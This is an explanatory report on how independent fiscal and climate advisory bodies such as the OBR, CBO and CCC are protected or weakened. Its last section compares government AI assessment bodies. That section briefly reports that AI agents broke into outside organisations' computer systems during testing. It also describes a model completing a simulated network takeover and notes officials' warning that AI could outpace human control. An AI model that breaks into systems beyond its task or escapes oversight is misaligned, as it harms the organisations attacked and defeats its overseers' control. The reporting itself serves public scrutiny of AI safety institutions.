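Official budget forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so there is an error to reduce. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, published in 2011, the economist Jeffrey Frankel examined official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, the forecast budget balance was better than the actual one by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In a £3,000 billion economy, the three-year error would be £45 billion. The bias was worse during booms,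 when governments assumed that the boom would continue.

Frankel also found that the bias was greater among countries bound by the euro area's limits on deficits. A finance minister who must show a deficit below 3% of GDP can raise taxes, cut spending or predict faster growth, and the last is the least painful. Chile, the main exception in his study, had panels of independent experts estimate long-run growth and copper prices, and its official forecasts were not over-optimistic.

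Two years later Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that euro-area governments over the 3% limit tended to forecast a rapid improvement that did not happen. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent body provided the budget forecasts. *Independent fiscal councils*, a larger 2019 study by Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues, linked the presence of a council to more accurate, less optimistic forecasts and to better compliance with fiscal rules.

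Having a council may not be enough. In a 2014 International Monetary Fund paper, Debrun and Tidiane Kinda compared councils with different powers and found better results where the council had legal guarantees of independence, monitored the fiscal rules and was prominent in public debate.

All these studies face the same difficulty, which is that countries that already manage their finances carefully may be more willing to create a fiscal council. Suppose that careful governments overestimate their budget balance by 0.5% of GDP and careless ones by 1.5%, whether or not they have a council. If only the careful governments set up councils, a comparison between countries will make councils appear to reduce the overestimate by 1% of GDP.

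Comparing each country with its own past removes this error, because a country that was always careful will show no improvement. But governments often create a council after a crisis or a change of government, when forecasts might have become more cautious even without one. A new chancellor created the OBR in 2010, and he had a strong incentive to reveal bad news early and blame it on his predecessors.

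A change in European law partly solves this problem. After the debt crisis, governments were required to set up independent bodies, so having one no longer shows that a government was already prudent. But the same reforms tightened the deficit rules, and lenders had become much stricter. Any of these changes could explain the better forecasts after 2013.

An effect on borrowing costs is even harder to isolate. The Resolution Foundation has told MPs that there is evidence of one, and the theory is sensible, since lenders charge less when they trust a government's figures. But they also charge less when they expect a government to repay, and the governments they trust to repay may be the ones most inclined to create a fiscal council. The mini-budget of September 2022 doesn't settle the question, because the missing forecast was only one possible reason for the jump in British borrowing costs.

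Forecasts are easier to compare within the United States, because the CBO and the White House forecast the same economy, so differences between them cannot come from one country being more prudent than another. The CBO's own reviews of its record have found its economic forecasts to be about as accurate as those of the administration and of private forecasters. This might mean that independence achieves little, or it might mean that the White House forecasts more carefully because the CBO will publish a rival set. The comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

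### Independent forecasters are often wrong

The OBR's most serious error has been its optimism about productivity, or output per hour of work. For most of its existence it assumed that productivity growth would soon return towards its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, and it kept pushing back the forecast recovery when none came. In November 2025 it cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points to 1% a year. This alone removed about £16 billion from expected tax revenue in 2029-30, more than the £9.9 billion of headroom Rachel Reeves had begun with.

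The effect on borrowing can be very large. In June 2010, the OBR's first Budget forecast put government borrowing in 2014-15 at £37 billion, but it turned out to be about £90 billion. The OBR had no political reason to be optimistic, and many private economists made the same mistake.

The CBO's best-known miss was its January 2001 projection that the federal government would run surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion, a difference of nearly $12 trillion. But the projection assumed that laws would stay the same, and Congress then cut taxes and paid for two wars and a response to a financial crisis. The CBO later attributed roughly 70% of the difference to new legislation. The rest, over $3 trillion, came from the economy and from other errors in the projection.

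It is difficult to judge a body by its forecasts when its warnings are supposed to change behaviour. If the CBO projects a dangerous rise in debt and Congress responds by raising taxes, the projection will look too pessimistic. The CBO can separate the effects of new laws from its own mistakes because it estimates the cost of each law. A body that warns of a rare disaster cannot do this so easily. If the disaster does not occur, the warning may have prompted the government to prevent it, or the danger may never have been serious.

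### Comply or explain in the European Union

The European Union has tried "comply or explain" in many countries at once. Under the Fiscal Compact, a treaty signed in 2012, most member states agreed to have independent bodies monitor whether they followed their fiscal rules. The European Commission's principles for doing this call on governments to follow these bodies' assessments or explain publicly why they have not. A 2013 regulation also required euro-area governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed.

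In October 2018, Italy's new government wanted to increase the deficit and forecast growth of 1.5% for 2019. The country's fiscal council, the Parliamentary Budget Office, refused to endorse the forecast, which it considered too optimistic. The finance minister, Giovanni Tria, told Parliament why he disagreed and kept the forecast. This met the system's requirement to explain, and the budget went ahead with the disputed figure.

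In December the government lowered its growth forecast to 1% and reduced the planned deficit. Pressure from the Commission, which had threatened disciplinary action, and from investors, who were demanding higher interest on Italian debt, forced the change. The council's public refusal probably helped them by making the forecast harder to defend, though the Commission had plenty of economists who could have reached the same conclusion. Growth in 2019 was well below even the revised figure, so the council had been right that the original forecast was too high.

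The obligation to comply or explain has varied between countries. Spain applies it broadly to its fiscal council's recommendations, and the council publishes follow-up reports on whether each public authority has done so. Publishing such reports is an inexpensive practice to copy, and it also puts on record when an authority does not respond. Elsewhere the obligation has covered only certain formal assessments, such as a finding that the government has deviated from its fiscal target, and a government may go years without receiving one.

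The Commission has not always met the standard it set for others. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors criticised it because it could disregard its own advisory council, the European Fiscal Board, without properly explaining why.

An EU directive adopted in 2024 to make national practice more uniform gives governments two months to comply with certain assessments by their fiscal councils or publish an explanation. The UK Treasury has a year to respond to the OBR's sustainability report. Member states had until the end of 2025 to put the directive into national law, so few governments have yet had to publish an explanation under the new deadline.

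## What protects such a body from a government that dislikes it?

An advisory body can influence a government only while it has staff, money and the right to report. If the body has its own statute, a minister can't abolish it without a vote in the legislature, though a government with a secure majority can usually win that vote. A statute does much less to stop a government from cutting the body's budget, leaving its top job empty or narrowing its remit.

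| Threat | CCC | OBR | CBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Needs an act of Parliament | Needs an act of Parliament | Needs an act of Congress, which the president can veto |
| Smaller budget | Four governments each decide their own grant, with no minimum | The Treasury sets the grant, and has promised funding three years ahead | Congress votes the money every year |
| Empty top job | Four governments must agree on a new chair | The chancellor nominates, with no deadline, and MPs can refuse | The old director can stay until congressional leaders choose another |
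| Narrower remit | Needs an act | Needs an act for the main duty, but the Treasury can redraft the Charter | Needs an act, but Congress can use other figures |

### Closing a body outright

Tony Abbott's government tried to close two climate bodies in Australia, only one of which had its own statute. A Labor government had set up the other, the Climate Commission, to inform the public about climate change, without passing an act. On 19 September 2013, the day after Abbott became prime minister, his environment minister rang the chief commissioner, Tim Flannery, to tell him the commission had been shut down, according to Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission*. The government said the closure was part of its plans to streamline the bureaucracy, *New Australian PM abolishes climate watchdog* (2013) reports.

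Abbott could not do the same to the Climate Change Authority, which had its own act and which its supporters had modelled closely on the CCC. Labor and Green senators voted down his first bill to abolish it in March 2014, according to The New Daily's *Abbott stifled as senate blocks bill to scrap climate authority* (2014), by 38 votes to 32, according to Regfollower. A second bill passed the lower house in June but stalled in the Senate and lapsed in April 2016, according to Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* (2014).

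The authority needed allies as well as a statute. Clive Palmer, whose small party held crucial votes in the Senate, agreed to support repealing the carbon tax but not abolishing the authority, according to The Conversation's *Ignored by the government, shrunk by resignations*. The carbon tax also had its own legislation, but Parliament repealed it that July.

Australia's Climate Change Authority survived in a weaker form. According to WordDisk's encyclopaedia entry *Climate Change Authority*, in 2014 and 2015 Parliament removed the authority's duties to review Australia's emissions caps and the country's progress towards its targets. RenewEconomy's *Budget papers reveal jobs to grow at CEFC* reports that a later budget left the authority without funds, but it kept going. Because it still existed in law, the Labor government elected in 2022 could rebuild it instead of starting again. Under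 Australia's Climate Change Act 2022, the authority advises on national targets, and a minister who rejects its advice must give Parliament reasons.

The CCC now faces a similar threat. On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act and abolish the committee. The party's briefing, *Repeal the Climate Change Act*, proposes an energy strategy that puts cheap energy first. A repeal bill is already before the Commons, but UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) lists it as a presentation bill, which any MP can introduce without debate and which very rarely becomes law. A government bill after the next general election, due by August 2029, would be a much greater danger.

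The House of Lords would give the CCC less protection than the Senate gave the Australian authority. The Lords can normally delay a bill for about a year but cannot stop it, and by convention they do not block a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto.

For most of the CCC's life, agreement between the parties protected it better than any of this. Bob Ward, of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, traces the Act to a bill that Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs introduced together in 2005. Lord Deben, one of those MPs, told him that only five MPs voted against the Act in 2008. While the main parties agreed, no party likely to govern wanted to repeal the Act.

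### Taking away the money

Hungary's Fiscal Council looked well protected when it began work in 2009. Its three members had nine-year terms, longer than two parliamentary terms, and public institutions had to supply any data it requested within two weeks (Kopits 2011, *Independent Fiscal Institutions*). Parliament had elected the members unanimously.

In November 2010 the council complained that the new government's draft budget did not show in enough detail how ministers had arrived at their main figures. The criticism was not especially harsh, and the council still expected the deficit to fall, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). But it also considered the government's medium-term projections grossly optimistic. A member of the governing party then proposed cutting the council's funding to almost nothing. The government later introduced a bill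 to disband the council's staff, replace its members and limit it to giving a broad opinion on each year's budget.

Kopits chaired the council, so he had a personal grievance, but Parliament did pass these changes. The government said it wanted to save money. According to WordDisk's encyclopaedia entry *Fiscal council of Hungary*, the council's budget fell from 835 million forints to 10 million, saving about $4 million at the entry's exchange rate. Kopits estimates that Hungary could save well over €1 billion a year in interest if lenders considered it as safe as comparable countries in the region. The council could not have achieved all of that alone, but closing it to save $4 million made little financial sense for a government with Hungary's debts.

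The same government also tried to remove the governor of the central bank, and failed. A European treaty protected the governor, Hungary's parliament could not change that treaty alone, and the European Central Bank objected. Only a Hungarian law protected the council, and the government had enough votes to change even the constitution. Kopits thinks probably only minimum standards set by the European Union could have saved the council. The EU has since adopted some standards for fiscal councils, but the OBR and the CBO have no comparable outside protection.

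Hungary still has a Fiscal Council, which says it operates under a 2011 act. The council can now block a budget. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* quotes the EU's objection that this restricts "the scope for action of the democratically elected legislature". A government could fill such a council with its own supporters and leave them in place to obstruct its successor.

Hugo Chávez closed Venezuela's congressional budget office in 2000, when it was only three years old. In Canada and Sweden, governments reacted to criticism by cutting or threatening to cut a fiscal council's funding, but both councils survived. Kopits believes that public opinion and financial markets are the main protection in such cases. If the OBR helps keep borrowing costs down, as Curtice and colleagues argue, a chancellor who damaged it might raise the government's interest bill. The CCC cannot count on markets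 for protection, since lenders have little reason to charge a government more for ignoring the CCC's advice.

The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) without repealing the law that created it. Congress had set up the OTA in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink Congress's own bureaucracy, and the next year they stopped funding the OTA, which cost about $20 million a year. It closed in September 1995. Because the 1972 law is still in force, Congress could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million for this, but the final spending law did not include the money.

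The CBO depends on the same annual funding decisions. In July 2017, while the CBO's estimates were damaging the Republican health bills, some House Republicans proposed abolishing the division that produces its cost estimates, but the House voted this down by 309 to 116. The CBO's usefulness probably protects it better than its founding law does, because Congress needs cost estimates to apply its own budget rules, whereas it could pass any bill without an OTA study.

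The OBR will receive the same cash budget in each of the next two years as in 2025–26, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). If prices rise by 2% a year, the budget will have lost about 4% of its value by the second year. The OBR welcomed the arrangement because it makes planning easier, and there is no sign that ministers meant it as a punishment. But a government that did want to punish the OBR could freeze its budget for longer and describe the freeze as ordinary spending restraint.

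### Leaving the top job empty

The OBR's recent troubles began with its own mistake. On 26 November 2025, people outside the OBR were able to open its Budget forecast before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had announced her measures, because the website's protections against early access had been set up wrongly. The OBR's investigation called this the "worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR", and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. Hansard's *OBR* (2025) records that a Treasury minister was making a statement to MPs about the error as he resigned.

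Hughes had also just sent the Treasury Committee an unusual letter explaining how the forecast had changed before the Budget. It showed that the OBR had told the Treasury at the end of October that the government was on course to meet its fiscal targets, while Reeves was preparing the public for tax rises. Opposition politicians accused her of letting Hughes take the blame for a difficult week. There is no evidence that ministers forced him out. The OBR says that ministers, advisers and officials did not pressure it that year to change its analysis.

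MPs can veto the dismissal of an OBR chair, but that power does not apply when a chair resigns. The Treasury did not begin recruiting a successor until 20 February 2026, and MPs approved Jonathan Haskel in mid-July, seven and a half months after Hughes had left. In the meantime, the two remaining members of the governing committee ran the OBR and produced the March forecast.

They may not have been able to do so indefinitely. In June the Labour MP John Grady told the Treasury Committee that the OBR was not properly constituted, because the 2011 Act says it "is to consist of" a chair and other members. A Treasury official replied that the Act explicitly allows the OBR to continue with a vacancy. The official was probably right about a temporary gap, but the Act sets no deadline for filling one. Grady thought that a long enough vacancy would go against what Parliament had intended.

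The delay also weakened the MPs' veto over appointments. The Treasury gave the committee only three weeks' notice before Haskel's hearing, although the committee had asked for nominations four and a half months before a post becomes vacant. Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) quotes the committee's complaint that the Treasury "cannot take a leisurely approach" and then expect MPs to hurry. If MPs had rejected Haskel in July, the Treasury would have had about a month to find someone else before the OBR had to start work on an October Budget. MPs could legally reject him, but doing so risked leaving the OBR without a chair for the year's most important forecast.

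The Treasury seems to have been slow rather than hostile, but a hostile government could cause the same delay deliberately, and that would be hard to prove. In Australia, the chair of the Climate Change Authority resigned on 8 September 2015, according to the authority's *Annual Report 2014–15*. The authority's *Annual Report 2017–18* dates his successor's appointment to May 2016, almost eight months later, although another of its reports gives October 2015.

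The publication error has also made the OBR slightly more dependent on the government. On the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, the OBR now publishes its market-sensitive reports on the government's more secure website. The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast there on the OBR's behalf. This does not let ministers change the text, but the OBR needed the government's help to release a document that might embarrass them.

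The CBO is better protected against vacancies, because its director can stay after a term ends until congressional leaders appoint a successor. But leaders who disliked the CBO's estimates could choose a more agreeable director without changing any law, and the present term ends in January 2027, as a new Congress begins. In June 2025 President Donald Trump claimed that Democrats controlled the CBO and that it had deliberately forecast low growth, although its director, Phillip Swagel, had been a Treasury official under George W. Bush.

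### Narrowing the remit

New Zealand's government has proposed reducing the role of its Climate Change Commission without abolishing it. The commission advises on emissions limits and on the government's plans for meeting them, and it reports on progress every year. In July 2026 the government introduced a bill that would end the commission's duty to advise on the plans, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* (2026). Ministers could still ask for this advice, and the progress reports would continue.

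The bill would also give ministers more time to reply. At present the commission's progress report is due in July, and the government must respond within three months. Under the bill, the commission would report in April and ministers would have until the end of the calendar year, about eight months, to reply. They would also have six months instead of three to answer the commission's report at the end of each emissions budget.

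The climate minister, Simon Watts, argues that the bill will "reduce unnecessary costs and duplication" (quoted in New Zealand National Party, *Improving how New Zealand plans for climate risks*, 2026). His argument is partly reasonable. For instance, the commission also gives advice in April on the country's emissions trading scheme, and issuing both documents together would let it use the same projections.

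The case for ending advice on the plans is weaker. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says the commission had judged the government's latest plan wholly inadequate, and believes ministers want to end the advice because they dislike it. Barton and Campion (2025), in *The government's dismantling of climate laws breaks years of cross-party agreement*, argue that the changes conflict with the law's purpose of making governments accountable for climate policy. The commission would still criticise ministers' progress, but it would no longer have to say in advance what a good plan should contain, so outsiders would find it harder to see which advice ministers had ignored.

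New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, so a government with a majority does not have to persuade a senate. One of the governing parties, ACT, wants to go further and abolish the commission, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT policy to disestablish Climate Change Commission revived*. However, Parliament does not appear to have passed the bill before the election of 7 November 2026. The final count left the governing parties with 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, as AP's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) reports. To stay in power they need Opportunity, a centrist party that has just won its first seats in Parliament. It is pro-environment, so it might be able to save the commission's role.

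### The democratic objection

Some politicians want to weaken these bodies because voters cannot remove the people who run them. The Conservative Party argues that the Climate Change Act has put energy policy "in the hands of the unelected Climate Change Committee", which does not have to answer for energy bills or the economy. Ministers can say the experts recommended an unpopular policy, and the committee can say ministers made the decision, so a family with a higher energy bill may not know whom to blame. Parliament has also set a carbon budget for 2038 to 2042, which will bind future governments unless they change the law.

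The Conservatives also complain that campaigners use the Act to challenge major projects in court. Their briefing cites cases about the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the government's road programme. The campaigners eventually lost all three, although lawsuits can delay a project and raise its cost even when they fail. Abolishing the committee while keeping the legal targets would not stop these challenges, because they do not depend on the committee's existence.

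From the left, Louise Haigh, a former Labour cabinet minister, argues in *The OBR is throttling Britain's economy* (Haigh, 2026) that the OBR's design narrows the choices open to elected governments. She does not want to abolish it. Her main complaint is that a five-year forecast favours quick spending cuts over services that prevent problems later. Suppose a programme for young children costs £1 billion a year and begins to save £2 billion a year in its tenth year. A five-year forecast would include the programme's costs but none of its savings, so a chancellor with little headroom has a reason to cancel it.

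Haigh goes too far when she says that only spending cuts count as savings. The OBR also counts tax rises, and it includes a policy's effect on growth if the policy would change the economy's potential output by at least 0.1% by the final year of the forecast. That is still a high threshold for a single programme, and benefits in year ten do not count. Her criticism of the five-year horizon is sound, and the Treasury Committee has since recommended the longer forecast she wanted, though not for testing the fiscal rules.

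Defenders of these bodies reply that elected politicians set the targets and may reject the advice. Ward points out that the CCC advises on how to comply with the Act and does not dictate policy. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee notes that the government is free to disagree with the OBR "and set policy accordingly". Abolishing the OBR would not reduce the debt, and Torsten Bell, then a Treasury minister, told MPs in June 2026 that the real constraints on chancellors were high debt and higher borrowing costs, which had added 2% of GDP to the government's interest bill.

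This reply works well for the CCC. Ministers accepted fewer than a quarter of the detailed recommendations they answered between 2009 and 2020, so the committee was not running climate policy. The reply is less convincing for the OBR, because Bell acknowledged that every government had accepted its forecasts. The Conservative MP John Glen, a former Treasury minister, suggested that rejecting one had become "virtually impossible in terms of presentation". Defenders who say that independent forecasts keep chancellors honest have to accept that the forecasts also put pressure on them.

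Keeping a body out of policy can reduce the conflict. Bell opposed letting the OBR assess opposition parties' plans, partly because a party might spend an election campaign calling it a "bunch of liars" and then have to rely on its forecasts in government. The CCC cannot avoid this problem so easily, because its job is to recommend policies as well as judge progress. A party that dislikes its recommendations has a reason to attack it.

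The best answer to the democratic objection is that elected politicians can reverse these arrangements. A chancellor can propose new fiscal rules, and a parliamentary majority can change a carbon budget or abolish the CCC. The Conservatives are asking voters to let them abolish it. Their complaint would be much stronger if the law made abolition impossible.

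## Who assesses advanced AI for governments now, and who must answer them?

At least six official bodies assess advanced AI for governments, and no law obliges a government to publish a reply to any of them. The scientific panel created by the EU's AI Act comes closest, because its warnings can lead to an investigation, but the European Commission decides whether to open one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has far more money than the CCC but is not set up by statute, so ministers can instruct, move or close it without asking Parliament.

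| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints | Access to companies' models | What it produces | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No act of its own | The UK government | Voluntary | Test results and research | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Act | European Commission | Through the Commission, which can compel companies | Advice and "qualified alerts" | Nobody, though an alert can lead to an investigation |
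| US testing centre | No founding act | US Commerce Department | Voluntary | Test results and guidance | Nobody |
| Pentagon AI Futures Steering Committee | Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Mostly senior officials who sit because of their posts | No special right | A report to Congress | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreement between governments | UK government chose the chair, and participating governments nominate advisers | None | A periodic review of the science | Nobody |
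| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | None | An annual report | Nobody |

### A unit of the Cabinet Office

The British government set up AISI in 2023. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI said that it employs over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026). They test the most capable models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, and study whether people can keep such systems under control. AISI publishes much of its research and tells developers privately about weaknesses. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that before releasing their models, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed many of the vulnerabilities AISI found.

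In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had included AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in one sentence that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Four months later, AISI's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

The move may well have helped AISI by bringing it closer to the prime minister. But Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. AISI depends on specialists who could earn more in the private sector, so losing staff would damage it more than it would damage most government units.

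Ministers also influence what AISI studies. In a 2025 letter published by UK Parliament, the minister then responsible said he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He had also set up a team inside AISI to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Both requests were reasonable, but no law would stop a later minister from telling AISI to drop an awkward subject. Ministers can also give the CCC directions, but not about the content of its advice.

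The government chooses AISI's leaders, and Parliament has no veto. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's strategy for getting economic benefits from AI. Her two jobs let her bring AISI's findings directly into that strategy, but they would put her in an awkward position if AISI concluded that the strategy was dangerous.

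The October 2026 Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, compared with about £8 million a year for the CCC. AISI therefore does better than the CCC on van Geest's test, which puts funding first, but its funding depends on the government continuing to value its work.

### Access by invitation

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI then resumed testing models, including Google's new Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

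The OBR's legal right to information applies to British government departments, whereas AISI needs information from private companies, most of them abroad. A British law could require companies to submit a model before selling it in the UK, and those that wanted British customers would have a reason to comply. The law would be much harder to enforce against a company whose own government had told it to refuse, or one that used a model only inside its American offices.

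The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published in November, identifies two further limits of voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to tell AISI about dangerous incidents. They also do not have to act if AISI considers a model less safe than they do, so they, like the government, can leave its findings unanswered.

### The statute that never came

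In its January 2025 reply to a Commons committee, the government said it would put AISI on a statutory footing. It also agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) says the statute was meant to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. Such a law could have made AISI permanent without giving it a right of access to models or the right the CCC has to a reply from ministers.

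According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports suggested a more ambitious bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

The consultation did not appear that spring. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister's answer, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), began with the government's view that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", meaning when a bank, hospital or other organisation uses them. That approach leaves open who should check a model before anyone uses it.

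By October, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was reporting rumours that the consultation had slipped into the following year. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) hearing that he expected the bill to be very narrow. He also complained that AISI had dropped algorithmic bias from its agenda when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that February. AISI's remit was not set in law, so ministers were able to narrow it without legislation.

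Nearly two years after the promise, AISI still has no basis in statute. In September 2026 the government updated Parliament on AI, after a summer in which AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) mentions a cyber security bill but no bill on frontier AI (the most capable models). A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

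The tone changed in October, when Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objecting that the accompanying measures contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked in November for an AI bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator separate from AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government is due to reply to the committee around the middle of January 2027, but it never has to reply to AISI, whose expertise the committee relies on.

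### What happened to the Mythos findings

In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI thought would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so it could not tell from the test whether the model would defeat a well-protected organisation.

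AISI followed this in May with evidence that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models, including Mythos Preview, were well above that trend.

The science and security secretaries of the day did not have to respond to the April tests, but the government wrote to business leaders that month in response, urging them to improve their cyber defences. It did not volunteer an official position on whether the findings called for new rules on developers, so MPs had to obtain one through parliamentary questions.

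On 28 April, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered an MP who had asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He repeated that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and said AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. On 20 May, another MP asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was enough. The minister, quoted by Westminster Brief, pointed to existing regulation and to new powers over chatbots, though chatbot rules have little to do with a model that can take over a company's network.

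Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a further question in June. The questioner said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a related model. The questioner wanted AISI to draw up "red lines" for AI systems used in Britain, which ministers could put into the promised bill.

The September update finally cited the finding AISI had published in May. It listed guidance, the cyber security bill and £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Most of these measures prepare Britain to withstand attacks. The update neither proposed duties for the companies that build the models nor explained why the government had decided against them.

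If AISI had had the CCC's right to a reply, the government would have owed Parliament a written answer by late July, the usual 107 days after mid-April and more than a month before the September update. But AISI had published measurements and made no recommendations to ministers, so ministers could have met the deadline by welcoming the research and listing their existing programmes. The Treasury has replied to the OBR in much the same way.

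### A letter answered within a day

The government responded much faster in November. On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their warning of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

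The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and promised to publish it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The prime minister set out four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and promised to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

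No reply to the CCC has ever come so quickly or from anyone so senior, which is a good argument for keeping AISI close to the prime minister. But the letter may not have caused the response. Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and he told MPs that he had taken a lot of advice before his statement. A new cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan can hardly have been prepared overnight. The letter more likely gave him expert support for an announcement he was already preparing, much as ministers have used the CCC's advice on carbon budgets.

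Burnham also controlled whether the public saw the letter. He asked AISI to publish it, but he could have kept it private and discussed it with officials. A prime minister would have less reason to make a future letter public if it criticised the government's own preparations. The CCC, by contrast, publishes its progress report whether or not ministers like it.

Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The announcement contained no promise of a law on frontier AI developers, so AISI's access remained voluntary.

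### The EU's qualified alerts

Unlike AISI, the EU's scientific panel has a basis in law. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to create a panel of independent experts to help it enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission selects up to 60 members, who must have no ties to AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone.

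Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which covers the most capable models and brings stricter duties. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company.

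The alert allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter, after informing a board of member state representatives. It can demand documents from the company and evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine. None of the other five bodies can start a process that might take a model off the market.

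But under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers. It does not have to investigate, or publish its reasons if it decides not to. A single US senator can force a ruling with a point of order, whereas the Commission decides whether to act on an alert from the EU's expert panel. The Commission also picks the experts and controls their access to models, since the panel can only ask it to request information from a company.

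This freedom lets the Commission disregard a false alarm from a panel of up to 60 part-time experts, and avoid an investigation that could expose trade secrets or unfairly damage a company's reputation. The Commission could keep this freedom even if it had to publish its reasons for taking no action, but it would sometimes have to omit the evidence from the public version.

### Two American bodies

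AISI's US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Neither step required an act of Congress. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

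The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. No one is required to respond to these evaluations. Yet the White House's request in September kept new American models from AISI for more than two weeks, without any new statute. Political backing can matter more to an assessor than its formal position, but the assessor can lose that backing if the president changes his mind.

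Congress did legislate for the other American body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, which the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 required the Pentagon to establish by 1 April 2026. The committee covers AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. It must consider how such systems might develop, how the military should adopt and control them, and what rivals such as China are doing.

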